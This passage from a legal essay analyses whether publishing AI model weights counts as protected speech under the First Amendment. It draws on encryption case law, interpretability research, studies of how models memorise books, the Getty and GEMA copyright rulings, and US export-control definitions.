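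The government might answer that the researchers communicate through their papers, and that weights are what they study. A virologist can publish an article about a dangerous mutation but may need a permit to ship a sample of the virus, even if her colleagues need it to check her work. Similarly, Mark and Scher think restricting the publication of AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which the government could justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, but they would let the government license the release of models.

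Supporters of open weights can reply that weights are information, so they are more like the measurements behind an article than like a virus. Barthold cites a 2011 Supreme Court decision that described facts as the starting point for much of the speech that advances human knowledge. The decision supports their argument, though Krause has since rejected a similar argument about gun files.

This argument may still be the easiest to support with evidence. The Third Circuit now asks how people use a file and who communicates through it. In response, researchers could cite papers in which one group published weights and another used them to confirm, correct or extend the result.

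The argument applies to any kind of model, but it is stronger for some publishers than for others. Mark and Scher stress that Bernstein wrote his program as an academic project, and that restricting a company's algorithms would raise different concerns. CDT itself advised NTIA that restrictions on commercial speakers are more likely to be constitutional. A company could still point to the scientists who download its models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a version of the industry letter that Microsoft published, says that open weights let universities build on advanced models without training their own. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open releases because it sells chips for running AI models, but that doesn't make the claim about universities false.

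A university and a company also both face the difficulty Corley had with his DVD program, because a file on a public website reaches everyone, not just researchers. If the government exempted approved researchers, officials would decide who counts as one, and in 1995 they might well have left out Daniel Bernstein, who was then a mathematics student.

### The rights of people who use the model

The fourth argument is that people need AI models to speak and learn, so keeping weights from them restricts their own First Amendment rights, whether or not the publisher is expressing anything. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) compare AI programs to cameras and voice recorders, which the First Amendment protects because people use them to gather information and create speech. EFF says that freedom of expression requires access to tools such as language models.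 Chilson and Whitehair add that hosting sites, app developers and ordinary users have speech interests of their own.

Barthold bases the right to learn from AI on Supreme Court decisions about readers and listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), federal law let the post office withhold a man's magazine from communist China unless he sent back a card saying he wanted it. The Court struck down the requirement because it limited his rights as the recipient. Barthold concludes that Americans may also receive a chatbot's answers, whether or not the chatbot or its developer counts as a speaker. This argument avoids Barrett's question about human choice, but a court would still have to agree that a right developed for human speech extends to machine-generated text.

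He also expects the government to argue that people have a right only to the information left after it regulates developers. He answers with *Smith v. California* (1959), in which Los Angeles convicted a bookseller over an obscene book in his shop. The Supreme Court reasoned that if booksellers were liable even for books whose contents they didn't know, they would stock fewer books and the public would have less to read. By the same reasoning, pressure on an AI company can restrict its users.

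However, Barthold's argument is about outputs, and **protection for a model's outputs does not by itself protect its weights.** A court could bar the government from censoring a chatbot's answers and still let it require a licence to publish the weights that produce them. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) take roughly this position in *Securing the Weights*. They treat weights as operational components and their distribution as conduct, a view they consider consistent with listeners' rights in AI outputs. Barthold himself accepts that the state can regulate a chatbot's cybersecurity, provided it does not regulate the content of its answers.

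To extend the argument to weights, its supporters need to show that hosted access to a model is not an adequate substitute for having its weights. Millions of people write and learn with hosted chatbots, which suggests that most of them don't need the weights.

The best reply is that hosted access depends on other people's permission. When Anthropic switched off two models to comply with the June order, Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes drafting software for lawyers, lost access along with every other customer. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company sued the government and called the harm "existential". A company that had already downloaded an open model could have kept working.

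Political independence is another reason to want the weights. Chilson and Whitehair say that the Abundance Institute builds its tools on Mixtral 8x7B partly because the institute takes part in debates about AI policy and may disagree with the companies that sell access to models. A group that criticises an AI company has good reason not to rely on that company's servers. CDT worries that a few companies with closed models could decide what knowledge and expression people can get from AI.

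These are good reasons to value open weights, but they don't all support a constitutional right. The First Amendment restrains the government, so a company doesn't violate it by refusing to answer a political question on its own service. Users have a stronger case when the government blocks open models they could use instead. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, which shows that the First Amendment can protect the materials people need for speech. A licence requirement that singled out language models might raise a similar concern, although language models, unlike paper and ink, could help someone break into a computer network.

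Because the rights belong to the users, this argument could protect a release by any publisher, even one with no message of its own. It is strongest for general language models, which people use to write and find information. A biologist could claim she needs a protein model for her research, but to agree, a court would have to accept a broader right to use research tools.

The argument is also harder to make for users abroad, because Barthold's cases concern Americans' right to receive information and an export rule is meant to keep weights from foreigners. The government could say that Americans remain free to download a model after proving who they are. But Anthropic turned its models off for everyone because it could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, and the operator of a public download page would probably find it no easier. If the only practical way to comply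 is to take the page down, the export rule also keeps the weights from Americans.

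## The argument that publishing weights is not speech

The civil society groups that warned NTIA in 2024 about export controls on weights relied on the encryption cases of the 1990s. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replied that those cases established much less than people remember. In his view, *Bernstein* means only that code can be speech, and a court must still decide whether a particular piece of code expresses anything and whether the government is regulating that expression or what the code does.

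This is a fair reading of *Bernstein*, since Judge Fletcher protected encryption source code as cryptographers use it and said that much other software is not expressive. It is a less fair reading of *Junger*, which protected source code in general. But a court could follow *Junger* and still hold that weights are not source code.

### Weights as instructions for inference

Rozenshtein argues that code counts as speech when its expressive role outweighs its functional one, and that the case for treating it as speech is weaker the less it resembles ordinary language, equations or musical notation. He places weights "comfortably on the non-speech side" because people mainly use them for inference (running a model on an input to get an output) and because he thinks even experts cannot learn what a model does by looking at its numbers.

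Suppose an engineer sends a colleague a weights file and the short program that loads it. The colleague may well read the program and suggest a better way to write one of its lines. She is very unlikely to have an opinion about any one of the billions of weights, and will probably just run the model.

Rozenshtein considers the objection that people learn as little from reading raw scientific data, such as seismograph output, as from reading weights, yet a ban on publishing that data would raise First Amendment concerns. He answers that people use such data to describe the world, while they use weights to make a computer do something. That distinction is weaker than it looks, because meteorologists feed satellite readings straight into forecasting programs. It would be odd if those readings lost protection because mainly computers process them.

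He also says that courts have avoided repeating Judge Patel's view that object code is protected. But in *Corley*, which he cites for its treatment of source code, the Second Circuit presumed that the First Amendment covers both source and object code when a programmer can learn something from them. A publisher in New York could therefore argue that a file can be speech even if most people cannot read it. She would still need to show that some people learn from weights the way programmers learn from object code.

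Rozenshtein's weighing test fails in the states that *Junger* covers, because the Sixth Circuit rejected Judge Gwin's version of it and left function to be considered at the scrutiny stage. That ruling does not make weights speech, because it concerned "a medium of expression" that also has a function. The government had conceded that scholars use encryption source code to convey ideas, but it would surely not concede the same about weights.

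The argument doesn't need the weighing test, because if people don't use weights to communicate with each other, there is no expression to weigh against the weights' function. Trevino and Nikolich concluded in April 2026 that weights should not receive First Amendment protection because they are mostly functional and "not used as a medium of human communication". Mark and Scher reached the same conclusion.

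Trevino and Nikolich cite security research in support, which describes weights as valuable assets that someone might steal or misuse. This adds little, since an unpublished novel can also be worth stealing. Their claim about communication matters much more, and because it concerns what people do, a publisher could answer it with evidence of scientific exchange.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called weights "the actual technology item itself" when he discussed the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic. That fits his view that a weights file is a thing and not a message. But "technology" in export law means information, so a government that used this label would find it somewhat harder to argue in court that weights convey no information. President Clinton avoided that difficulty in 1996 by declaring that encryption software was not "technology".

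### The exceptions Rozenshtein allows

Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would apply if releasing a model were itself a political statement. For example, a developer might post her weights on the day a licensing law takes effect, with a note saying that nobody should need permission to publish software. A court would apply the draft-card test, and she would probably lose because she could publish the note without the model.

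His other exception is for limits that stop people from using models. He compares a model to a video game. The government could not ban the sale of a game, even though the object code on the disc is not itself protected, because the ban would keep people from playing it. He expects this exception to matter little for weights because most people use hosted models.

He concedes more with this comparison than he suggests. If a game's unreadable code is protected because of what appears on the screen, then the First Amendment can restrict a ban on a weights file even if nobody reads the file. It then matters more whether a model's outputs are expression in the way a game is, and if so, whose expression they are.

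### Kerr's padlock

Soon after *Junger* was decided, Orin Kerr made a more general objection to it, in a passage that Rozenshtein quotes. He argued that if communicating ideas were enough for protection, everything would be expression and there would be no line between speech and conduct. A new padlock communicates ideas about itself very well, since a friend of the designer would learn more by taking it apart than by reading a description, but by the same logic a kick in the shins communicates the idea of a kick in the shins.

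The Sixth Circuit's holding, read alone, is open to this objection. The court protected source code because people use it to exchange ideas about programming, but people can also use a padlock to exchange ideas about locks. The court also quoted an old Supreme Court statement that the First Amendment protects all ideas with "even the slightest redeeming social importance", and a clever lock contains at least one such idea.

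However, Kerr changes the court's wording when he applies it to the padlock. He uses the phrase "the most efficient and precise means by which to communicate ideas" for ideas about the lock itself, whereas the sentence in the opinion ends with "about cryptography". A programmer can use a few lines of code to explain a method that works in thousands of other programs. Locksmiths may well pass locks around, but they don't use them to communicate with each other as programmers use code.

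The holding is therefore too broad, as Kerr argues, because the court protected all source code without asking whether anyone uses a given program to explain something. But he is wrong to suggest that the court's reasons apply equally to everything else.

A defender of *Junger* might also reply that calling everything expressive is harmless, because a court can consider function when it applies scrutiny, and a law against bank robbery would easily survive. But judges would then have to review every safety rule for cars and medicines under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has ruled this out by holding that a "kernel of expression" is not enough for First Amendment protection.

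Kerr's padlock comparison fits weights better than it fit Junger's program. Researchers who switch off some of a model's weights to see whether it can still rhyme learn about the model much as the friend learns about the lock. If a publisher argues only that her weights convey information about the model, Kerr can reply that a padlock also conveys information about itself. Her argument would be stronger if she showed that the weights convey information about another subject, such as how proteins fold, and that other scientists learn about that subject from the file.

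### The missing speaker

In the 2024 Lawfare article *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argued that a model's weights are almost never anyone's expression, because people neither write nor read them. They argued that weights fail both parts of the *Spence* test for expressive conduct, because nobody intends them to convey a particular message and nobody would understand it.

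The same essay rejects the argument, drawn from the comparison with video games, that a model is speech because of what it outputs. The designer of a narrative game has a story to tell, while a chatbot's developer wants it to handle any subject. ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing. It can also produce the opinion that Paul was the best Beatle, even if everyone at the company disagrees.

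Salib develops this point in a law review article, *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. He compares developers to parents, who influence what their children say but are not speaking when the children talk. An AI system has no constitutional rights. A company's speech rights come from those of the people in it, so it cannot claim the outputs as speech if none of those people is speaking through them.

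Developers do shape a model after its initial training. In one common method, people rate a model's answers, and a program adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Salib thinks this gives the model only general guidance. He says most of what it learned earlier has to stay the same, or it might no longer produce coherent text.

The obvious reply to the claim that no human writes weights is that photographers don't choose the value of each pixel either, yet photographs have First Amendment protection. In 1884, the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had posed him and arranged the costume and light. The comparison shows that a person can express something through numbers that a machine produced. But the photographer and everyone who bought a print could see what the picture showed, which people can't do by looking at weights.

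The Wilde case also concerned copyright, and Fromer warned in 2001 that "expression" has different meanings in copyright and First Amendment law. Burning a flag can be protected speech even though it cannot be copyrighted, and an obscene film may have a copyright but no First Amendment protection. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) considers it an open question whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters makes someone the author of a model's weights. Even a clear answer to that copyright question would not settle whether publishing the weights is speech.

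The argument that weights must convey a particular message is even weaker. In *Hurley* (1995), a case about who could march in a Boston parade, the Supreme Court said that expression doesn't need a narrow message that can be summed up, because requiring one would leave Jackson Pollock's paintings unprotected. The Sixth Circuit took its remark about Pollock from that case. A publisher that failed the *Spence* test would therefore not lose on that ground if it could persuade a court that weights are more like a painting or a compilation than like conduct.

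Editors of compilations don't have to know or endorse everything they publish, either. An encyclopedia editor who knows nothing about rootworms still has a right to print the entry on them. But a person wrote that entry, whereas the chatbot's description has no human author. So the comparison to compilations works only if a court agrees with Paradis that weights are a compilation of the texts used to train them.

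A broader reply is that human choices during training make the model expressive. In June 2026, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, and four other organisations supported Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use the chatbot Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026) argues that people at Anthropic "created Claude, shaped its expression" and wrote its usage policy to reflect their values. In January 2026, Anthropic had published a constitution setting out values and safeguards it wanted Claude to have.

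This is a good answer to the comparison with parents. A company expresses a view when it decides what its model should refuse to do, explains the decision publicly and trains the model accordingly. Users encounter that view when the model refuses. Users of an open model could train the refusals away, but the company doesn't lose its rights because of that, just as an author doesn't lose hers because readers can cross out her sentences.

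But the reply covers only part of what is in the weights. A model's ability to find security flaws in software is not an opinion, even if its refusal to exploit them reflects one. The brief also concerned a government trying to make a company change its safeguards. A licence rule for models with dangerous hacking abilities could apply regardless of the values the developer had chosen, so it would interfere much less with those choices.

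In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson admit that it may be hard to decide whether developers' rights extend to outputs that no human could predict. They add that courts may never need to decide, because users have rights of their own. This sidesteps the problem of the missing speaker, and Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein partly agree.

### Tools for expression and California's SB 1047

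The three professors think the First Amendment is relevant to AI, and that a court should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. But they regard general models as tools that people use to compose, transmit or refine their own expression, or for other purposes such as designing proteins. Salib's examples of tools for expression include loudspeakers, radio waves and theatres. The First Amendment protects such tools to some extent, but less than it protects speech.

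Salib applies intermediate scrutiny to outputs that people use as tools. When people only want to read or hear a model's answers, he would uphold a rule that serves a "legitimate" and "bona fide" government interest. This very lenient test echoes the wording of a 1972 Supreme Court decision that let the government refuse a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. But courts defer heavily to the government on who may enter the country. A dispute over a published file seems closer to *Lamont*, the case that readers of magazines from communist China won.

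If a general language model is a tool for expression, a court could apply intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on publishing its weights even if it held that publishing them is not speech. The Sixth Circuit seems to have expected that level of scrutiny for Junger's code. But the professors describe designing proteins as a use that expresses nothing, so on their account the government would need little justification to restrict a model built only for that.

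They applied this reasoning to SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of very large AI models. When they wrote, the bill required developers to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extreme dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon that could kill many people. Developers who couldn't certify this had to take precautions against misuse. The professors acknowledged that an open-weight release would probably make those precautions impossible, so the bill would have prevented some releases.

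All three thought the bill would pass intermediate scrutiny because it targeted what models can do and applied only to serious hazards, though they disagreed about whether it was good policy. They would have objected if regulators had rejected every certification without reading it or deliberately set standards that nobody could meet.

They also argued that even if weights are expressive, dangerous capabilities would almost certainly be a kind of speech the government may restrict, such as speech integral to a crime or material help to foreign terrorists. This is the least convincing part of their essay. The Supreme Court's decision on helping terrorists concerned people who wanted to work with particular groups, which the Court distinguished from independent advocacy. Someone who posts a model publicly has not agreed to help any particular group.

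California's legislature passed an amended version of the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, so no court ruled on it. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't make them certify a model as safe before releasing it.

A court that upheld SB 1047 could still have struck down an export licence rule. The bill would have had developers assess their own models against a stated list of dangers, while a developer who needs an export licence has to ask an official for permission and wait for the answer.

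## Whether weights can be read and whose expression they hold

Rozenshtein thinks nobody can read a weights file, and Paradis thinks it encodes a body of speech. Both could be right, because a file can hold writing that nobody can read by looking at it. There are three separate questions here: whether a person can read the numbers directly, whether someone with the right tools can recover ideas from them, and whether they contain anyone's expression.

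### From a regression table to 140 gigabytes

An economist who studies house prices might publish this formula, with the area in square metres and the walk in minutes:

price = 20,000 + 3,000 × floor area − 1,500 × walk to the station

The numbers 3,000 and −1,500 are weights in the same sense as a language model's weights. They mean that each extra square metre goes with a price $3,000 higher, and each extra minute's walk with a price $1,500 lower. Journals print tables of such numbers, called regression coefficients, and few people would doubt that they are speech.

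Yet no human wrote the coefficients. The economist chose the data and the form of the equation, and a computer found the values that made the errors smallest. Training a model works in roughly the same way. The formula is also functional, since anyone can put it in a spreadsheet and price houses with it. So weights can't be disqualified as speech just because a computer produced them or just because a machine can use them.

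A language model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Printed at 500 numbers to a page, the weights would fill 280,000 volumes of 500 pages. Someone who read one number a second without stopping would finish in about 2,200 years.

A model's size, whether three numbers or 70 billion, is a poor basis for deciding whether its weights are protected speech. A library of 280,000 ordinary books is also more than anyone can read, and the First Amendment protects those books.

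Along the way, the reader loses the labels. Every weight in the house-price formula multiplies something with a name, and that can still be true in a larger model. A very simple program for recognising handwritten digits looks at images of 28 by 28 pixels and has one weight for each combination of pixel and digit, 7,840 in all. These weights are unreadable as a table, but printing the 784 weights for the digit 0 as a picture, with high values light and low values dark, shows something like a blurry ring.

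The labels disappear when a model has a second layer. Suppose it first calculates an intermediate quantity h from two inputs, and then multiplies h by a further weight v:

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

price = v × h

A higher w₁ can raise the price if v is positive or lower it if v is negative, so nobody can say what w₁ means without looking at v. Nor is h itself an area or a distance. The weights are also partly arbitrary, because doubling w₁ and w₂ while halving v leaves the model's predictions exactly the same. A large language model has dozens of layers, each with thousands of unnamed quantities like h.

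Even in this toy model with only three weights, a single unnamed quantity makes the weights hard to read directly. Yet an economist who printed them in an article, with a paragraph explaining them, would surely be speaking. A court could still distinguish weights from a musical score, because a musician knows what each note means and nobody knows what w₁ means alone. But the economist's article suggests that a court would do better to look at how people use the numbers than at the numbers themselves, as Fromer recommended and the Third Circuit now does.

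Rozenshtein is right that people cannot read a large model's weights directly. He printed the source code of a toy model beside some of its weights and observed that anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, while a skilled engineer could find no meaning in the numbers. But he wrote that people cannot understand a model without running it or, "at the very least", using sophisticated computational analysis, and researchers have become much better at such analysis since he wrote this in 2024.

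### What tools can recover

In their essay, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein cited the state of this research as evidence that weights are not speech. They wrote, in a passage that Paradis quotes, that leading experts needed months and large amounts of computing power "to even begin unpacking" a medium-sized model.

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described how they traced individual steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model. The second network's components, called features, each tend to respond to one recognisable idea, such as Texas or a word that rhymes with "grab it". They then gave the model a prompt and worked out which features influenced which others.

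When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer, Austin. To check that these features were a step in the calculation, they replaced them with the features for California, and the model answered Sacramento. In another test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

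These results show that researchers can read some of what a model calculates, but the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours to analyse, and the explanation covered only part of what the model had calculated. The researchers also chose the labels, so "Texas" is their interpretation of a feature, and the experiment with California is the evidence for it.

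The researchers could do this because they worked for the company that had the weights. Later in 2025, Anthropic helped release tools that let outsiders trace smaller open-weight models in the same way. This supports the claim that publishing weights makes a kind of science possible, but the method still involves running the model and watching what happens inside it.

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to reading the weights themselves. In November 2025 they described small language models trained with nearly all the weights set to zero, which leaves few connections to follow. One task was to close a piece of text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The part of the model that did this was small enough to draw as a diagram. It detected which mark had come first and copied it to the end. But such a model needs far more computing power than an ordinary one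 of similar ability.

If a developer published a model like that so others could study how it works, the comparison with Junger's program would be fairly good. The comparison would be much weaker for the models companies release, because their developers train them to perform well and accept that the result will be unreadable.

Most of these discoveries are also about the model, so they are open to Kerr's objection that a padlock conveys information about itself. A better answer is that researchers have used published weights to learn about proteins. Elana Simon and James Zou of Stanford applied similar methods to ESM-2, an open-weight protein model from Meta, and found up to about 2,500 interpretable features in a single layer. Many of these matched things biologists already knew about, such as where proteins bind to other molecules. Some also pointed to entries that seemed to be missing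 from a protein database.

Few people do this kind of work, so it might not persuade a court that cares about typical use. The Second Circuit was less demanding in *Corley*, where it mattered that programmers could learn something from a file, even though most people only wanted to run it. A publisher in that circuit could offer the protein research as evidence. Her case would be weaker for a chatbot whose weights nobody had yet examined.

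### Books inside the weights

Whether weights contain someone's expression is partly a question of fact, and experiments can answer some of it. Rozenshtein himself allows that weights are, in a sense, "a kind of highly compressed version" of the training data. Most of that data is compressed so severely that nobody could recover the original, but models also memorise some passages word for word.

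Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of 200 books they could extract from 14 models. All the books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. The researchers gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this test every ten characters through the whole book, which took about 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby*.

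The probability of a passage is the probabilities of its tokens multiplied together, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. A model that gives each correct token a 90% chance will produce a 50-token passage only about 0.5% of the time, because 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts. For a 50-token passage, that requires an average probability of about 87% for each correct token.

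The results varied widely. For two books, the table shows the share of each book that lay within passages a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its Llama models.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
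| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B had also memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, although on average it had memorised only about 0.6% of passages from Books3. It produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole of *Harry Potter* when given just the book's first few words.

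To check that this was memory and not good guessing, Cooper and colleagues tested the Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. In the one book they describe in detail, no passage except the copyright notice and some popular quotations had more than a ten-trillionth of one per cent chance of being reproduced. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. It could reproduce only four short passages from a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. All four were famous quotations that probably appeared elsewhere in its training data, such as lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

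These controls are convincing. The figures probably understate memorisation, because a passage with one changed word counted as a failure. But only half the books were chosen at random. The researchers picked the rest, partly because they expected popular titles to show more memorisation, so the results are better evidence about particular books than about Books3 as a whole.

Some weights files therefore do contain expression. The 70-billion-weight model, for example, contains a children's novel. But that expression is J. K. Rowling's, and the company that trained the model did not mean to include it in this form.

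That makes memorisation an awkward argument for a publisher of weights. Distributing other people's writing can be speech, as bookselling is, but the First Amendment gives no right to distribute infringing copies. In copyright cases, AI companies typically argue that their models hold only "statistical correlations" and no one's particular work. A company that later told a court its weights were speech because they encode books would have to explain why its position had changed. It could avoid this problem by relying on older works that are free to copy, or by arguing that its choice of training data is expressive whether or not any text survives in the weights.

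The memorised text is also a tiny part of the file. *Harry Potter* takes up less than a megabyte as plain text, and the model takes up 140,000 megabytes. If a gunmaker engraves a poem on a rifle, the poem is speech, but the government can still require a licence to export the rifle. A developer who argued that weights are protected because they contain memorised novels would face much the same problem.

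### What copyright courts have decided

In November 2025, courts in England and Germany ruled within days of each other on whether a trained model is a copy of works used to train it, and they reached opposite results.

In the English case, Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. One of Getty's claims was that the model was itself an infringing copy, which Stability had brought into the country. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes the central finding by Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who held that the weights neither contain an infringing copy nor are one. She described them as purely the product of patterns and features learned in training.

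The judge nevertheless let Getty appeal. In the High Court of England and Wales' *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, she called the point novel and important and said "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on it. Getty was due to argue the appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The outcome could matter especially for open-weight releases. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the weights enter the United Kingdom only when someone downloads them. People who use the web version send their requests to servers abroad. If Getty wins, Stability might escape liability by keeping the model on its own servers abroad, and copyright law would discourage publishing weights much as an export control would.

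In the German case, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics in answer to very simple requests, such as asking for the lyrics of a named song. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that memorising the lyrics in the model was itself an act of reproduction (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). The court called the lyrics "reproducibly fixed" in the model's parameters (quoted in Taylor Wessing, 2025) and thought it unnecessary to settle the details of how memorisation works.

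OpenAI argued that GEMA needed to point to specific data inside the model. According to Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court*, the court rejected this and compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards much of a recording but still contains the song. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* reports that the court considered it enough that people could, with some probability, make the work perceptible again using appropriate tools. OpenAI decided to appeal, and MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question* predicts that memorisation will be the main issue.

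The same court went further on July 31, 2026, in a case GEMA brought against Suno, whose model turns text prompts into music. Conventus Law reports that six compositions were at issue, including "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5". GEMA gave the model only lyrics, a style and a title, and repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times. When the output contained the original melody, the court reasoned that the melody could only have come from the model, because the same words would fit many other tunes.

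Suno replied that its parameters were far too small to hold even 1% of its training data. The court answered that GEMA was complaining about six songs and had never claimed that the model stored all of the data. The experiments on books support that answer, since a model can memorise very little of its training data on average and still contain almost all of one work. The Suno ruling is open to appeal.

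The English and German rulings conflict less than they seem to. Smith found that Stable Diffusion did not store Getty's works, while the Munich judges saw lyrics and melodies that the models had produced. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, predict that American courts will take a similar practical approach and find a copy in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this unsatisfying as policy. It would also leave hard cases, such as a tune that appears once in 176 attempts. That probability, about 0.6%, is well above the threshold in the book experiments, but the tune is hardly straightforward to extract.

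No American ruling is known to have settled whether weights are copies. The judge in Kadrey's lawsuit against Meta did not analyse the question, according to Taylor Wessing. The Munich court applied US copyright law to Suno's training in the United States but left open whether the weights contained further copies under that law.

The European Union's highest court may not settle it soon either. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher complained about the chatbot Gemini. On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He saw no evidence that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. He discussed the subject anyway, but warned that some of his views on it were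 provisional (Szpunar, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, 2026).

### Why a copy need not be speech

A publisher of weights could cite the Munich rulings in an American court to argue that weights hold expression, which would help her answer the claim that a model contains only statistics. The rulings would be of little use to her beyond that, because copyright law and the First Amendment protect different people against different things.

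In copyright, the question is whether an object contains a particular author's work. It does not matter whether anyone is trying to communicate, so a crate of pirated novels infringes even if no one opens it. Unreadability is central to Rozenshtein's argument, but it is no obstacle in copyright, because the US Copyright Act defines a copy as something from which people can perceive a work directly or "with the aid of a machine or device".

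A First Amendment claim depends on what the government is restricting and why. It doesn't require an original author or a copy. The coefficients in the house-price study are facts that anyone may reprint without infringing copyright, but a law against publishing them would plainly restrict speech.

For the same reason, the English ruling supports the government less than it might appear to. Smith's description of weights as the product of learned patterns would fit the economist's coefficients equally well. A court could fully accept that description and still hold that publishing weights is speech. It could also accept the Munich court's view and still hold that an export licence is a reasonable control on a tool that contains some songs.

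### The comparison with digital music and images

Paradis responds to the complaint that weights are unreadable by comparing them to other electronic speech. Nearly all of it takes a form that people cannot read, such as the pits in a CD-ROM or pulses of light in a cable, and a computer has to decode it. A song is still considered protected while it travels through a cable.

That is a good answer to the claim that a file must be readable to be speech. The harder objection is that a weights file produces output only when a user adds a prompt, and the output depends on the prompt. A music recording plays one particular song, so the musician knows what listeners will hear, and an official who wants to ban the song can listen to it first.

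If a model chooses among 100,000 tokens at each step, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible sequences of 50 tokens. Most are gibberish, and the weights make some far more likely than others, but nobody at the company has looked through even the sensible ones.

A model differs from a music player mainly in that the user has to write a prompt, and the developer doesn't know what that prompt will be. Randomness is less important because a user can turn it off. The same prompt then normally produces the same answer every time, just as a player produces the same song.

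Memorised works are an exception. When Llama 3.1 70B turns the opening words of *Harry Potter* into the rest of the book, the weights work much like a compressed file and the prompt like the name of a track. The Munich court in the Suno case similarly likened the model to a JPEG image whose information is scattered through the file. Paradis's comparison is therefore sound for memorised passages, but much less so for an answer about a user's tax return, which did not exist in any form before the user asked.

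Paradis concedes that language models abstract their data far more than formats designed to reproduce it faithfully, and that they generally don't convey distinct ideas as a sentence does. He argues that neither fact matters legally. The Supreme Court protects music, which has no literal meaning, and it has not reserved strict scrutiny for intelligible ideas. Justice Samuel Alito's separate opinion in *Moody* suggested such a limit, but Paradis thinks adopting it would mean revisiting decades of settled law.

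He is probably right that speech need not have a definite meaning, or even a fixed form. A jazz solo has neither, and the First Amendment protects it. But a musician plays the solo. To treat a model's answers the same way, a court would have to decide whether they are the expression of the developer or of the user who writes the prompt.

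## Whether export rules treat weights as technology, software or neither

Export officials have to decide what kind of item a weights file is, but not whose expression it holds. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) sort items into commodities, software and "technology", and the exclusion for published material covers only the last two. In January 2025 the Commerce Department listed the weights of certain closed models as "technology", but it removed that entry in November 2026. Anyone classifying a weights file today has to use the general definitions, which fit blueprints and ordinary programs much better than they fit weights.

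### The definitions applied to a weights file

As of August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* defined the key terms roughly as follows:

- "Technology" is information necessary to develop, produce, use, operate, maintain or repair an item. It can take almost any form, including "models, formulae, tables" and electronic media.
- Software is a collection of one or more programs stored in a tangible medium.
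- A program is "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process", in a form that a computer can execute or that someone can convert into one.

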